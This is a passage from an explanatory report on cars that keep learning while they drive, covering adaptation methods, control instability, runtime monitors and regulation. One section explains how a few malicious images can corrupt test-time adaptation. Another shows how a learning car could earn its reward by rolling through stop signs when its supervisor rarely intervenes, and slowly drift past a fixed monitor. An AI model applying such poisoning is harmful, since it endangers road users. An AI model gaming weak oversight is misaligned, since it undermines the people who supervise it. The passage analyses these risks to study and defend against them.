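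A bigger problem is that the model would learn much less about driving from the position signal in a driverless car. These tests used recordings of people driving, so shortly after each prediction, the model received the position a competent human had actually driven to. In a driverless car, the model decides where the car goes. If it plans a bad path and the car follows it, the predicted and actual positions match, and there is no error to learn from. The signal would still pick up a skid, because the car would leave the planned path.

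The method could work much better in a car that a person drives some of the time. Fang and colleagues describe a closed-loop simulation in which the adapted UniAD finished a route where the original had collided with a car cutting in, but one drive can't show whether the method works in general.

Testing the three openpilot estimates at their extremes takes eight combinations. UniAD's 30,210 adjustable weights would have 2^30,210 combinations even if each weight could take only two values. That is too many to test in advance, so the method depends on its automatic checks during the drive.

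### Is ordinary retraining any better?

*ContinualDrive* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) treated two planners as if they were already in service and retrained them offline on new recordings, one group of driving situations at a time, in 24 runs that varied the method and the order. In closed-loop simulation, none of the 24 updated planners was measurably better than the one it was meant to replace.

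One planner's open-loop error improved in 6 of 12 runs, but its closed-loop scores fell in all 12. Training on all the groups together avoided much of the damage but didn't beat the original.

So new data may not improve a model, whether the model learns in the car or in a data centre. But a developer who trains models offline can review 24 failed updates and release none of them.

Retraining aimed at a known weakness can achieve a lot more than adaptation. Luo and colleagues used it to cut AutoVLA's simulated collisions with a pedestrian by about two thirds, while adaptation cut UniAD's collision rate on noisy images by about a quarter. The models and problems differ, so this comparison is only rough. A fairer test would be to retrain UniAD offline on noisy images and then measure how much adaptation adds. Adaptation would probably add most for kinds of noise the developers hadn't anticipated.

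### AdaptAV and its teacher in the cloud

*AdaptAV*, by Zhu, Ungrupulithaya and colleagues, describes a system in which the car streams compressed video to a data centre, where a larger detector labels the objects in it. The data centre retrains the car's small detector on those labels and sends it back. The small detector has 3.2 million weights and takes about 5 milliseconds per image, while the large one has 41 million and would take 130 milliseconds on the car's computer.

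The researchers first trained both detectors on Waymo's public dataset, then switched to BDD100K, a dataset not used in that training. The small detector initially scored 0.6 out of 100 for finding cars. After retraining on four batches of images, it scored nearly 60.

This gain looks enormous mainly because the starting point was so bad. The same detector had scored 49 for cars on Waymo's images, but at first it found almost no cars in the new ones, and no developer would deploy a detector in that state. Even a single pass through the new images improved it drastically.

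The large detector makes mistakes too. On Waymo's images it scored 45 for detecting people, compared with 17 for the small one. Any pedestrian it misses is also missing from the new labels, which is the same problem as in KITTI.

Ten passes of training took 178 seconds in the cloud, which is fast but still too slow for the second Waymo car. Zhu and colleagues also tried the system on a small shuttle, about 3 feet by 6, which sent 14,000 images, or roughly 15 minutes of video. The detector's error fell over four rounds of retraining. This shows that the small detector came to agree with the large cloud model, which had supplied the labels, but not that the shuttle drove more safely.

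Zhu and colleagues describe no safety test between retraining the detector and using it. A basic test would take little time, since at 5 milliseconds per image the car's computer could run 4,000 test images in 20 seconds. The computer can also run the old and new detectors side by side with less than a millisecond of extra delay, so it could compare them before switching. A closed-loop driving test would take longer, and the system would lose some of the speed that makes it attractive.

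AdaptAV is offline learning by the strict definition, because the weights stay fixed between downloads. It works like fleet learning for a single car, but updates arrive in minutes instead of weeks and don't go through release tests.

### Trial and error on a real vehicle

The broadest form of online learning is reinforcement learning on the vehicle itself. In 2018, the British company Wayve used it to teach a small electric car to follow a lane on a private road. The reward was the distance the car covered before the safety driver took over, so the driver both kept the car safe and provided the feedback it learned from.

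*FastRLAP* (Stachowicz, Shah and colleagues, 2023) avoided the need for a safety driver by using a car a tenth of normal size. The car was rewarded for speed towards the next checkpoint and penalised for hitting things or getting stuck. The part of the network that interprets camera images was trained beforehand on another robot's recordings and then left unchanged. A separate workstation trained the part that chooses the steering and speed, at about 800 updates a second. Half of each training batch came from one slow lap driven by a person.

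On five real courses, the car completed its first lap without a collision after 4 to 19 minutes. On one outdoor course, where the slow lap took 43 seconds, the car's best lap took 17.1 seconds, slightly faster than a human expert's 18, although its last few laps were typically closer to 23. On a larger course, its best lap took 62 seconds, compared with the expert's 40, and it still typically collided three times a lap at the end of training.

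The car was expected to crash during training, and after each collision a simple program got it moving again so that training could continue. The researchers capped the speed at 4.5 metres per second in most experiments to protect the car. A full-sized car on a street can't learn this way, even if it needs only a few minutes of training.

Later work has mostly gone in two directions, one of which is faster racing, still with small cars. *Drive Fast, Learn Faster* (2025) reports lap times up to 11.5 per cent better than those of a good conventional controller, after training directly on the physical car. *ReBound* (2026) describes earlier experiments on cars of this size in which a conventional controller supervised the learning or brought the car back after it left the track.

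The other approach is to drive more slowly, with a human supervisor. In *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), a ground vehicle trained on the campus roads of Tianjin University, among pedestrians, bicycles and other vehicles. Of these learning experiments, this one came closest to ordinary traffic. The vehicle made 100,000 decisions at ten a second, which would take nearly three hours, although the paper reports roughly two.

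*From Learning to Mastery* (2025) gives a better idea of the supervisor's workload. For the first 10,000 decisions, the vehicle behaved almost randomly and the supervisor took over often. Takeovers rose again around decision 50,000, when the researchers introduced pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles. By decision 80,000, the vehicle could complete its training route unaided. The researchers then tried it on a second route.

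A vehicle can learn to handle some situations better than its supervisor does. In *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026), the supervising expert usually stopped abruptly when another vehicle cut in. Over nine cycles of driving and retraining, the learning vehicle found a path behind the other vehicle and avoided some unnecessary stops.

*Beyond Safe Execution* (2026) replaces much of the human supervision with software. Its ground vehicle first learned from 24 human drives around an obstacle, 12 on each side. The researchers then blocked one side and let the vehicle refine its driving while a safety controller checked each action before the vehicle took it. They also wanted the driving itself to improve, so that the controller would have less to correct. They froze the weights before testing the vehicle on a corner it had never practised.

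## How a self-modifying vehicle becomes erratic

A car that keeps learning can become dangerous even if every adjustment makes its model fit the latest measurements better. Engineers discovered this long before neural networks drove cars, in adaptive control, where a controller adjusts its own settings as it runs.

Suppose a car estimates how much sideways acceleration it gets from a steering command *x*. The true gain is 2, but a steady crosswind adds 0.05, which the car's model leaves out:

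true response: *y* = 2*x* + 0.05

car's model: *y* = *kx*

On an almost straight road, with *x* = 0.1, the car measures 0.25. A gain of 2.5 fits this perfectly, so the estimate drifts up by 0.05 ÷ 0.1 = 0.5. In a bend with *x* = 1, the wrong gain adds an error of 0.5, ten times the disturbance. (The wind still contributes its 0.05, so the prediction is off by 0.45 overall.)

The car then steers too little. If the bend requires a sideways acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the car commands 2 ÷ 2.5 = 0.8 and gets only 1.65 metres per second squared. Unless something else corrects the steering, the car is 0.7 metres wide of its path after two seconds.

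More driving on the same road doesn't help, because a week of it would still give an estimate of 2.5. The car needs bends to tell the gain from the wind. Åström derives the same error for a simple controlled system in *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*. In that system, the output is exactly on target, but the estimate is wrong by the disturbance divided by the target.

### Why the errors come in bursts

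The estimate drifts slowly and recovers quickly. A common rule for updating it is:

*k*(new) = *k* + γ*x*(*y* − *kx*)

Here γ sets the speed of learning. If γ is 0.5, each update on the straight road moves the estimate only 0.5 per cent of the remaining way to 2.5. With ten updates a second, the estimate gets 95 per cent of the way there in a minute. In the bend, each update halves the error, so three updates cut it from 0.45 to about 0.06. An engineer reviewing the recording would see a minute of excellent predictions, a sudden mistake, and then excellent predictions again.

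When the estimate also controls the system, such mistakes can repeat. In Åström's example, the controller uses its estimate to cancel the system's own tendency to move away from the target. While the estimate stays roughly constant, each deviation from the resting point leads to the next:

next deviation = (true value − estimate) × current deviation

If the estimate is 0.5 too high, each deviation is half the size of the last, in the opposite direction, and the system settles. If it is 1.1 too high, each deviation is 10 per cent larger than the last, so after 20 steps the swings are nearly seven times as large. The disturbance is then small compared with the swings, so the controller can correct its estimate. The swings die away and the drift starts again, a pattern engineers call bursting.

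Fast vibrations can cause drift too. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, studied controllers whose settings change at a rate proportional to the product of a measured signal and the error. Suppose the two signals vibrate at the same frequency, with amplitudes *c* and *a*, and one lags the other by an angle φ. Each signal averages zero, but their product averages:

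½ × *a* × *c* × cos φ

With amplitudes of 0.2 and 0.1 and no lag, the setting rises by 0.01 a second, or 0.6 a minute, while the vibration lasts.

In one simulation, the controller had to hold a constant output while a disturbance oscillated at about 1.3 cycles per second. The output seemed to settle into a steady ripple, but one of the controller's settings kept drifting, and the system became unstable within ten minutes. Halving the disturbance quadruples the time to instability, because the drift depends on the product of two signals and the disturbance affects both. Rohrs and colleagues concluded that reducing a persistent disturbance only delays the failure.

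In an earlier version of the work, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) said that the algorithms could not be used for practical adaptive control. In the 1985 version, they limited this claim to the algorithms as published and acknowledged that sufficiently varied commands might keep them stable. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) noted that this slow instability does not occur in feedback systems with fixed parameters.

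Testing a car only at the extremes of its permitted settings can miss instability. In another simulation, the system became violently unstable while its settings were still well inside the range that a standard analysis had found stable. Engineers who test openpilot's steering estimates at fixed values therefore also need to test the system while those values are changing.

These simulations show that a controller can look accurate right up until it becomes unstable. Because they modeled simple controllers, they don't show how often a real car would fail.

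### What happened to the X-15

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams died when his X-15, an experimental rocket plane, broke up in flight. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only aerospace flight accident in which crew died on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

The X-15 flew through both dense and extremely thin air, so the effect of its control surfaces varied enormously. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, describes how one X-15's adaptive controller, the MH-96, handled this. It multiplied the difference between the desired and actual rotation rates by a gain, which it kept raising until it detected signs of oscillation and then lowered. This gave a quick response throughout the flight, but it also kept the plane close to instability. Pilots generally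 rated this X-15 at least as highly as the two with conventional controllers.

*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, reconstructs the flight second by second. The accident began one minute after launch, when arcing in the motor of a wingtip experiment disturbed the plane's electrical system. The disturbance lasted nearly three minutes, during which Adams had no reliable control. Management had not required the equipment to be tested in flight conditions before it was installed.

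Ground control received erratic data and reports of malfunctions, but told Adams that he was in "real good shape" 36 seconds before he reported a spin. His main instrument had two display modes, and the evidence suggests he responded to one as if it were the other. He also had an extremely high workload.

Adams came out of the spin in an upside-down dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 began driving the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second, and 17 seconds after that the plane started to break up. Barshi and colleagues attribute the destruction to this oscillation. They think Adams would probably have prevented it by turning the MH-96 off when he switched to manual control, which he apparently forgot to do. They also think the flight could very likely have been recovered if ground control had ended the mission at the first clear signs of trouble.

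Dydek and colleagues had earlier reproduced much of the accident in a simulation and found that the aircraft would have survived with a modern adaptive controller. But they modelled the electrical fault as an 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in one control surface, so the result depends on that assumption. NASA (2015) likewise identifies the electrical fault as the initiating event and says the control system contributed.

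The MH-96's designers wanted a high gain, and the controller was known to oscillate near the maximum, so its failure differed from that of the car in the crosswind. The accident is good evidence that a self-adjusting controller can make an existing emergency fatal, but weak evidence that slow drift will make cars crash.

### When a network learns from its own answers

A driving network has far more adjustable numbers, or weights, than these controllers, and several skills often depend on the same weights. Training the network on one kind of road can therefore make it perform worse on another, which researchers call forgetting.

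Suppose each update moves one of the network's weights 0.1 per cent of the way towards the value that suits the current road. After *n* updates, the original value's share of the weight is 0.999ⁿ. At ten updates a second, that share falls to 37 per cent after 100 seconds and 0.25 per cent after ten minutes. If the network also uses this weight to recognise pedestrians, ten minutes on an empty motorway could ruin its ability to do so. Weights that the motorway images don't affect would stay the same, so the damage depends on how many weights the two tasks share.

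Researchers have seen driving models forget during offline training, for example when Luo and colleagues left ordinary driving out of their training mix. A car could limit forgetting by training on old recordings alongside its new experience, but only for the skills the recordings cover.

Test-time adaptation can also turn a doubtful answer into a firm mistake. Let *q* be the probability that a detector gives for a pedestrian, and let *z* = ln(*q* ÷ (1 − *q*)) be the score behind it. Lowering the entropy changes the score in steps like this:

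*z*(new) = *z* + *z* × *q*(1 − *q*)

The adaptation strengthens whichever answer is ahead, even if only slightly. When *q* is below 0.5, the score is negative, and each step makes it more negative. In the earlier fog example, ten steps reduce the estimate for a real pedestrian from 0.4 to 0.1. If the estimate had started at 0.6, the same ten steps would have raised it to 0.9.

Because the weights are shared, the estimates for other pedestrians in the fog may fall too. The next updates then push down any that drop below 0.5. Using the network's own outputs as labels causes the same problem.

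A short test can miss this kind of collapse. Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, adapted image classifiers to long sequences of pictures whose distortions gradually changed. All but one of the leading adaptation methods they tested, including some designed to prevent collapse, eventually did worse than a model that had not adapted. Restoring the original weights every 1,000 steps worked at least as well as the more elaborate methods.

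The classifiers didn't drive, so these results don't give a failure rate for cars. But they are a good reason to distrust short driving tests. Fang and colleagues gave seven planners only one adjustment each on NAVSIM. That test can't show what would happen after the 36,000 adjustments a car could make in an hour.

### A few hostile images

Adaptation also lets attackers change how a network handles images they haven't altered. In *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) mixed a small share of malicious images into the batches that classifiers were adapting to. The classifiers then mislabeled unaltered images in the same batches. The attack worked on six adaptation methods.

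This is possible because some methods use the current batch to recalculate the average and spread of each internal signal in the normalisation layers, then subtract the average and divide by the spread. Suppose a batch contains 190 harmless images, in which a signal averages 0 with a spread of 1, and ten malicious ones, in which it has a value of 20. The average for the whole batch is now 1 and the spread is about 4.5. A strong signal of 2 in a harmless image becomes (2 − 1) ÷ 4.5, or about 0.22, so the network may no longer recognise what is in the image.

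The malicious images make up only 5 per cent of this batch. A car that adapted to its last 200 camera frames, at 36 frames a second, would collect ten malicious frames in less than a third of a second. However, producing a value of 20 with a printed poster is much harder than editing an image file, and Wu and colleagues attacked image classifiers, not moving cars.

An attack like this bypasses the uploading, labelling and release testing that a poisoned training clip has to get through. It would normally affect only the cars that passed the poster, but it could take effect within seconds. If the changed weights persist, the car might make mistakes miles away, and investigators would have no obvious reason to connect them to the poster.

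### Rewards, neighbours and mismatched fleets

A car that learns by trial and error can find ways to earn its reward without driving well, much as ReCogDrive avoided collisions by braking for pedestrians who weren't there.

On the road, the reward may depend on a person's attention. Suppose a car gains 3 points for the time it saves by rolling through a stop sign, and loses 20 if its supervisor takes over. If the supervisor intervenes with probability *p*, rolling through earns on average:

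3 − 20*p*

This is positive whenever *p* is below 0.15. The car therefore learns to stop fully if its supervisor catches one rolling stop in five, but learns to roll through if the supervisor catches only one in ten. People tend to supervise less well as automation does more of the work, so the car could start rolling through stops after months of driving well.

Learning cars may also confuse one another. Suppose two cars keep meeting at a narrow bridge, and each predicts that the other will do whatever it did last time. If both waited last time, each expects the other to wait again, so both go. The next time, each expects the other to go, so both wait. Each car has learned accurately from the last encounter, but its prediction is wrong every time because the other car has learned too. This is a thought experiment, and real cars would see each other coming. But tests with one learning car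 among ordinary traffic wouldn't reveal the problem.

Over time, the cars in a fleet would also stop behaving alike. If each car had its own weights, engineers might be unable to reproduce one car's crash in another, and a fix that worked on the original model might fail on some of the modified copies.

Recording the changes would at least let investigators reconstruct exactly which model was driving before a crash, although nobody would have tested that model beforehand. The 30,210 adjustable weights in Fang and colleagues' version of UniAD would take up about 120 kilobytes at four bytes each. Saving them ten times a second for the last 30 seconds before the crash would need only 36 megabytes.

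### Limits on what the car can learn

Fixed bounds are the simplest safeguard. Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, proves how much they can help. For a broad class of estimators with no guarantee of varied inputs, the worst error that keeps recurring is:

largest input × largest possible error in the estimate + disturbance

In the steering example, suppose the car may learn any gain from 1.4 to 2.6. The true gain is 2, so the estimate can be wrong by at most 0.6. With commands of up to 1 and a disturbance of 0.05, the worst error is 0.65. Making the disturbance ten times smaller reduces this only to 0.605, because on a straight enough road even a tiny disturbance can push the estimate to its limit. Narrowing the permitted range helps much more, but leaves the car less room to adapt to worn tyres.

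Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, show that a form of bounding can keep an adaptive system robust when its model leaves out some of the machine's behaviour. Their result covers linear systems that don't change over time and whose full state the controller can measure, so it doesn't apply to a neural network driving through traffic.

A network's output can change a lot even when each weight is only allowed to move slightly. Suppose an output adds up 1,000 signals of size 1, each multiplied by a weight that can move by 0.005. If the weights move in random directions, the output typically changes by about 0.16. If they all move in the direction that raises the output, it changes by 5. Learning tends to coordinate the weights in this way because the algorithm calculates which direction each one should move.

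Engineers can also add a dead zone, which stops the car from learning when the error is small enough to be noise. If the car ignores errors below 0.06, the crosswind of 0.05 can't pull a correct estimate away from 2. But on the straight road, where *x* is 0.1, the dead zone also hides a real change in the gain of up to 0.06 ÷ 0.1 = 0.6, which produces an error of up to 0.6 in the bend. Tsakalis shows that dead zones lose their guarantee against bursts when the system changes over time, as a car does when its tyres wear or it reaches a wet road.

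The car could instead learn only when its inputs are informative. In a commentary printed with the paper by Rohrs and colleagues, Åström suggests monitoring how varied the inputs are and, when they aren't varied enough, either adding small test movements or switching adaptation off. If the car in the crosswind learned only from steering commands of at least 0.5, the wind could shift its estimate by at most 0.1. Adding test movements would mean wiggling the steering on a straight road, which passengers would dislike and other drivers might misread.

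Another option is to pull the estimate back towards its original value. If λ sets the strength of the pull, the crosswind's effect on the estimate falls to:

drift = 0.05*x* ÷ (*x*² + λ)

At *x* = 0.1 with λ = 0.01, the pull halves the drift, from 0.5 to 0.25. But the car can't distinguish false changes in gain from real ones, so if ice reduces the true gain from 2 to 1, the same pull means the car learns only half of that change on the straight road.

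Periodic resets limit how long errors can build up. The estimate in the crosswind drifts almost to 2.5 within a minute, so a daily reset would do very little. A reset every five seconds would limit the drift to about 0.11, but the car would lose anything that takes longer to learn. Resetting in the middle of a bend could make the steering change suddenly, so engineers might prefer to reset the estimate when the car is parked. Openpilot already resets its estimate of tyre stiffness between drives.

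### Checking a change before the car uses it

These limits don't test whether the changed model drives well. One way to test this is runtime verification, in which the car observes its situation, works out a possible change, and adopts it only after checking that the changed system would still be safe. This check replaces the developer's release test, so it has to be fast and reliable.

A mathematical proof of safety would be ideal, but it is hard to produce for large networks and open traffic. The car could run simulations instead. By the earlier 3/*n* formula, 300 scenarios without a failure would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the model fails in at most 1 per cent of similar scenarios. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take three million scenarios without a failure. If each took ten seconds to simulate, testing a single change would take nearly a year.

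A quicker check will miss more harmful changes, and frequent updates create more chances to miss one. Suppose 1 in 100 proposed changes is harmful and the check misses 1 in 1,000 of those. At ten proposals a second, the car would adopt a harmful change about once every three hours.

Even a crude check can help, as it did in Fang and colleagues' noise tests. But that check compared the car's predicted and actual positions at a single recent moment, so a change could pass even if it made the car worse at handling something it had last encountered a month earlier.

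Checking a change is much more practical if the car doesn't need it immediately. The car could collect proposed changes during the day and test them overnight while charging. It could also send them to the manufacturer, which has more computing power and a larger collection of difficult scenes. But more thorough testing makes the system more like ordinary fleet learning and less able to adapt to short-lived conditions, such as ice that will be gone by morning.

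### A monitor that can overrule the driving model

The other scheme handles bad changes that get through. A runtime monitor, separate from the learning model, checks the car's behaviour and switches to a backup when it detects a fault. Rohrs and colleagues similarly suggested that engineers using adaptive controllers keep a known stable controller ready. In a car, the backup could be the original frozen driving model or a simpler program that brings the car to a stop.

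Driver assistance already works roughly this way, with a human as the monitor and the backup. The X-15 shows the weakness of depending on a person to make the switch. Adams could turn off the adaptive controller, but he was dealing with several other failures at the time.

Waymo's cars carry an automatic monitor, although their driving model doesn't learn on the road. Waymo describes it as a separate, AI-based validation layer that compares every proposed path with physical limits and traffic law. If a path breaks a limit or risks a collision, the layer acts as a "hard backstop". Waymo doesn't explain in detail what the car does instead.

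The same arrangement could limit the effects of some mistakes made by a model that did learn on the road, as long as the monitor stayed fixed. Engineers could then test the monitor before release and rely on the results afterwards. If the monitor learned too, it could gradually come to accept the driving model's mistakes.

The monitor and the driving model also need to fail in different ways. According to Waymo, the part of its foundation model that generates paths also produces signals for validating them, and the software in the car mirrors that structure. An error in recognising the scene could therefore affect both the path and the check. Waymo described the validation layer in December 2025, but seven of its cars drove into closed freeway lanes the following May, possibly because they failed to recognise the construction zone. A monitor can't enforce the rule against entering a closed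 lane unless the car has detected the closure.

The backup also needs enough time to work. In the earlier pedestrian example, the car that arrived too fast needed to brake at 9 metres per second squared. Even a perfect backup that took over at that point might hit the pedestrian on a damp road. The monitor therefore has to intervene while the situation still looks manageable, so it will sometimes override a model that would have avoided a collision.

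### Can a monitor recognise unsafe driving?

Some faults are easy to recognise, such as a path that crosses a wall or needs more grip than the tyres have. Judging a situation that depends on other people is much harder.

Time to collision is a useful measure, but it does not measure how severe the collision would be. A criticality index is meant to correct this by dividing the square of the speed by the time to collision. Two seconds from a collision, a car travelling at 10 metres per second scores 50 and one at 30 metres per second scores 450. Neither measure accounts for a wet road, a badly calibrated sensor or what the other driver is about to do.

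A self-driving car and a human-driven car are approaching each other on a country road, each at 25 metres per second. They are 100 metres apart and on course to pass with 1.5 metres between them. A monitor that projects constant speed and direction detects no danger. But if the human driver drifts towards the self-driving car at 1 metre per second, the gap will close before the cars meet two seconds later, and they will collide. A monitor that treated every possible drift as a threat would stop the car for almost all oncoming traffic. To do better, it has to estimate how likely the drift is, which requires a prediction of human behaviour much like the one it is supposed to check.

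A monitor with fixed thresholds can also miss a slow decline. Suppose it requires a gap of at least one second to the car in front. The released model keeps a two-second gap, which is 60 metres at 30 metres per second. Over several months, the learning model shortens this to 1.05 seconds, or 31.5 metres. Every path still passes, but the car has lost nearly half of its following distance.

Engineers could catch this by having the monitor compare the learning model with the original one over many drives, and restore the original weights if the typical gap to the car ahead shrinks too much. They would have to decide in advance which habits to track. Following distance is an obvious choice, but the school bus fault in Waymo's released software involved a more specific habit, which was whether a car that had already stopped for a bus stayed stopped.

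## What the rules say about learning after approval

In Europe, Japan and many other places, a public authority must approve a new type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. The authority examines a few vehicles and the manufacturer's documents, and its approval covers every vehicle built to the same design. This system, known as type approval, works only if the other vehicles are the same as the ones the authority examined.

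*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, which sets the EU's rules for approving driverless vehicles, treats vehicles as one type if they don't differ in essential aspects, such as the design of the driving system. If each car adjusted its own weights, one approved type could become thousands of slightly different ones that nobody had tested.

The regulation also requires a way to identify the software that the approval covers. When a car records an event such as a collision, the record must show which software the car had at the time. If a car kept changing its weights under the same identification number, investigators couldn't use that number to tell which model had been driving.

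### The UN rules of June 2026

In June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted two sets of rules for driverless systems, with the same technical requirements. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that have agreed to recognise one another's type approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 belongs to a separate agreement that also includes countries without type approval, such as the US.

Manufacturers must have an audited system for managing safety, show that their driving system poses no unreasonable risk, and keep monitoring it after release, according to UN News in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. In March 2026, Japan's representative said the drafts rely more on this kind of evidence than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to the session report in *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) from GlobalAutoRegs, a site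 that collects and summarises the forum's documents.

Its short summaries of Regulation No. 185 and GTR No. 26 mention neither a ban on cars that learn as they drive nor permission for them. The full texts may say more, but the list of further work suggests that the negotiators left at least part of the question open. The list, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, includes "software parameter adaptation", "system updates and thresholds" and end-to-end AI. Software parameter adaptation could cover anything from openpilot's steering estimates to changes in a driving network's weights.

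Under rules like these, a manufacturer that wanted its cars to learn after approval would presumably have to cover that learning in the safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe enough. It would have to show that every model the learning could produce is acceptable. That is feasible for openpilot's three steering estimates, which have fixed limits, but very hard for the 30,210 adjustable weights in UniAD.

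Regulation No. 185 isn't in force yet. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the parties to the agreement six months to object. If more than a fifth of them object, the regulation fails. Otherwise it takes effect at the end of January 2027 for every party that hasn't objected or given notice that it won't apply the regulation yet. The US, Canada and China aren't parties to the agreement. UN News had expected the regulation to take effect sooner, about a month after its adoption in June.

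They did all vote for GTR No. 26, which the forum established on 24 June 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), twelve parties voted in favour, including the EU, Japan and the UK, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. The vote doesn't directly bind any manufacturer. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each party is expected to start a process for adopting some or all of the GTR into its national rules. If a party decides that it can't, it tells the forum why in writing.

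The negotiators plan to start the second phase of their work in December 2026. They expect intermediate drafts by January 2028 and final ones by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. An international rule on in-vehicle learning is therefore probably years away.

### What counts as a new version

An older rule, UN Regulation No. 156, governs software updates for both ordinary and driverless cars. It requires manufacturers to have an audited process for managing updates. Before sending out an update, the manufacturer must check whether it affects anything an authority approved. If it does, the manufacturer must go back to the authority, which may have to extend the approval or grant a new one. Other updates can go out without this step.

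The rules for driver assistance are similar. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) has sections on identifying software and on extending an approval when the vehicle type changes.

This arrangement suits offline learning, because retraining produces a file that the manufacturer can identify, test and hold back until it has permission. If a car changes its own weights on the road, an authority has no chance to examine the new version before the car drives with it.

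According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of a UN text on AI in vehicles, learning in regulated safety systems "does not occur as incremental training in the field". Retraining creates a new version, which needs fresh validation, verification and assessment before release under Regulation No. 156.

This sentence would prohibit online learning in those systems if it were binding, but GlobalAutoRegs lists the text without a title, a date or any record of adoption. The sentence also reads more like a description of current practice than a prohibition. The text is therefore weak evidence of what the law requires, though it is good evidence of what its drafters assume.

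The forum did adopt an earlier text in June 2024, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises in *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024). The text recommends that AI updates not significantly modify certified functions unless the manufacturer resumes the certification process. It is also guidance; the drafters first called it a resolution but renamed it a "guidance document" in January 2024 because it was still immature.

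Much depends on how "significantly" is interpreted. Retraining can change every weight in a network and barely affect how the vehicle drives, while changing only a few weights can make it start driving past stopped school buses. Counting changed weights or lines of code is therefore a poor way to decide which updates need approval. The manufacturer has to test how the driving has changed, and the authority then has to decide how far to trust those tests.

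### One car or the whole fleet?

In 2017, well before these texts, an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport minister published 20 rules for automated driving. They were ethical recommendations, not law. Rule 18 allows vehicles to teach themselves during operation, but only to the extent that this makes them safer. The vehicles must also meet the safety requirements for functions that control the vehicle, and must not undermine the commission's other rules.

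The rule sets a sensible condition but provides no way to check whether a car meets it. Only testing can show whether a car has become safer by teaching itself, so the problem of testing each change returns.

The commission also recommended passing relevant driving scenarios to a neutral body, which could use them to develop common standards and acceptance tests. Other developers could then learn from a crash whose recording now stays with one company. The UN forum is only starting similar work, and its task force on exchanging scenario information holds its first meeting on 17 December 2026.

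In February 2021, Russia proposed that the forum's experts treat AI as ordinary software and set no design requirements for it. GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial intelligence definition and specifics of its application for automated road vehicles* (2021) reproduces the discussion. Russia's expert thought it was impossible to verify how well an AI system performs. The expert from CLEPA, which represents parts suppliers, disagreed and pointed to black-box testing and statistical methods.

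CLEPA's expert also said the rules would need to address continuous learning in an individual vehicle, rather than a whole fleet. The participants ran out of time to discuss this.

The experts returned to online learning in September 2022, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The motoring federation FIA and the carmakers' association OICA agreed that if a new version of AI software is relevant to the type approval, it needs approval under Regulation No. 156 before deployment. The expert from the International Telecommunication Union wanted such software frozen and tested first. The American expert questioned whether AI needed regulating at all.

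OICA took this position even though its members, the carmakers, would benefit most from releasing updates freely. But they could still argue that a particular update isn't relevant to the approval.

### What European law adds

The EU's driverless regulation covers three uses: driving within a predefined area, driving a fixed route between two hubs, and automated parking. It relies on Regulation No. 156 for software updates. It also requires manufacturers to have processes for keeping the driving system safe as sensors wear out and new traffic situations arise. Sensor wear and new traffic situations are two of the main reasons for wanting cars to learn on the road, but a manufacturer can also handle them by retraining centrally and sending out updates. Every driverless system must support such updates.

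A driverless car must also "adapt its behaviour to the surrounding traffic conditions". This doesn't give it permission to learn, because a car with a frozen model already adapts in this sense when it slows down for a queue.

The Commission amended the regulation in March 2026, mainly to add detailed requirements for automated parking at up to 30 km/h. Until then, manufacturers using the EU's scheme for driverless vehicles could register at most 1,500 vehicles of a type per year. The EU is lifting this limit, starting with parking (European Commission, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, 2026). The amendment leaves the section on software updates unchanged.

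The EU's AI Act of 2024 deals more explicitly with systems that keep learning. Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems to guard against feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence what it learns next. Such a loop would occur if a driving model trained on its own rolling stops.

Under Article 43, a high-risk system normally needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. However, a system that continues to learn can change without another assessment if the developer set out the changes in advance and the original assessment covered them. This exception would suit openpilot's steering estimates much better than a network that can change thousands of its weights.

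These provisions barely apply to cars, though. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to vehicles covered by the EU's type-approval laws. Instead, the Commission must take one group of the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. That group includes Article 15, which covers feedback loops, but not the exception in Article 43. The Commission could write a similar exception for cars, but the Act doesn't require it to.

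### The United States and China

The US has no type approval. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, which mainly cover features such as brakes, lights and crash protection, not how well software drives. They don't need NHTSA's permission to release a retrained model. If the model has a safety defect, the manufacturer must report and fix it, and NHTSA can investigate and order a recall.

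Unlike type approval, this system doesn't depend on a fixed version, so a company could in principle sell a car that learns as it drives, as long as the car still met the federal standards. The company would be responsible for how the car changed. A recall would be much more difficult than Waymo's have been. Waymo could say that every car with a certain software version had the towed-truck fault, but a company whose cars modified themselves would have to test each one to find out which had learned the fault.

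NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance on driverless systems and opened a year-long consultation on 31 July 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the proposed topics include safety cases, monitoring after deployment and "post-deployment enhancement", which could well cover retraining.

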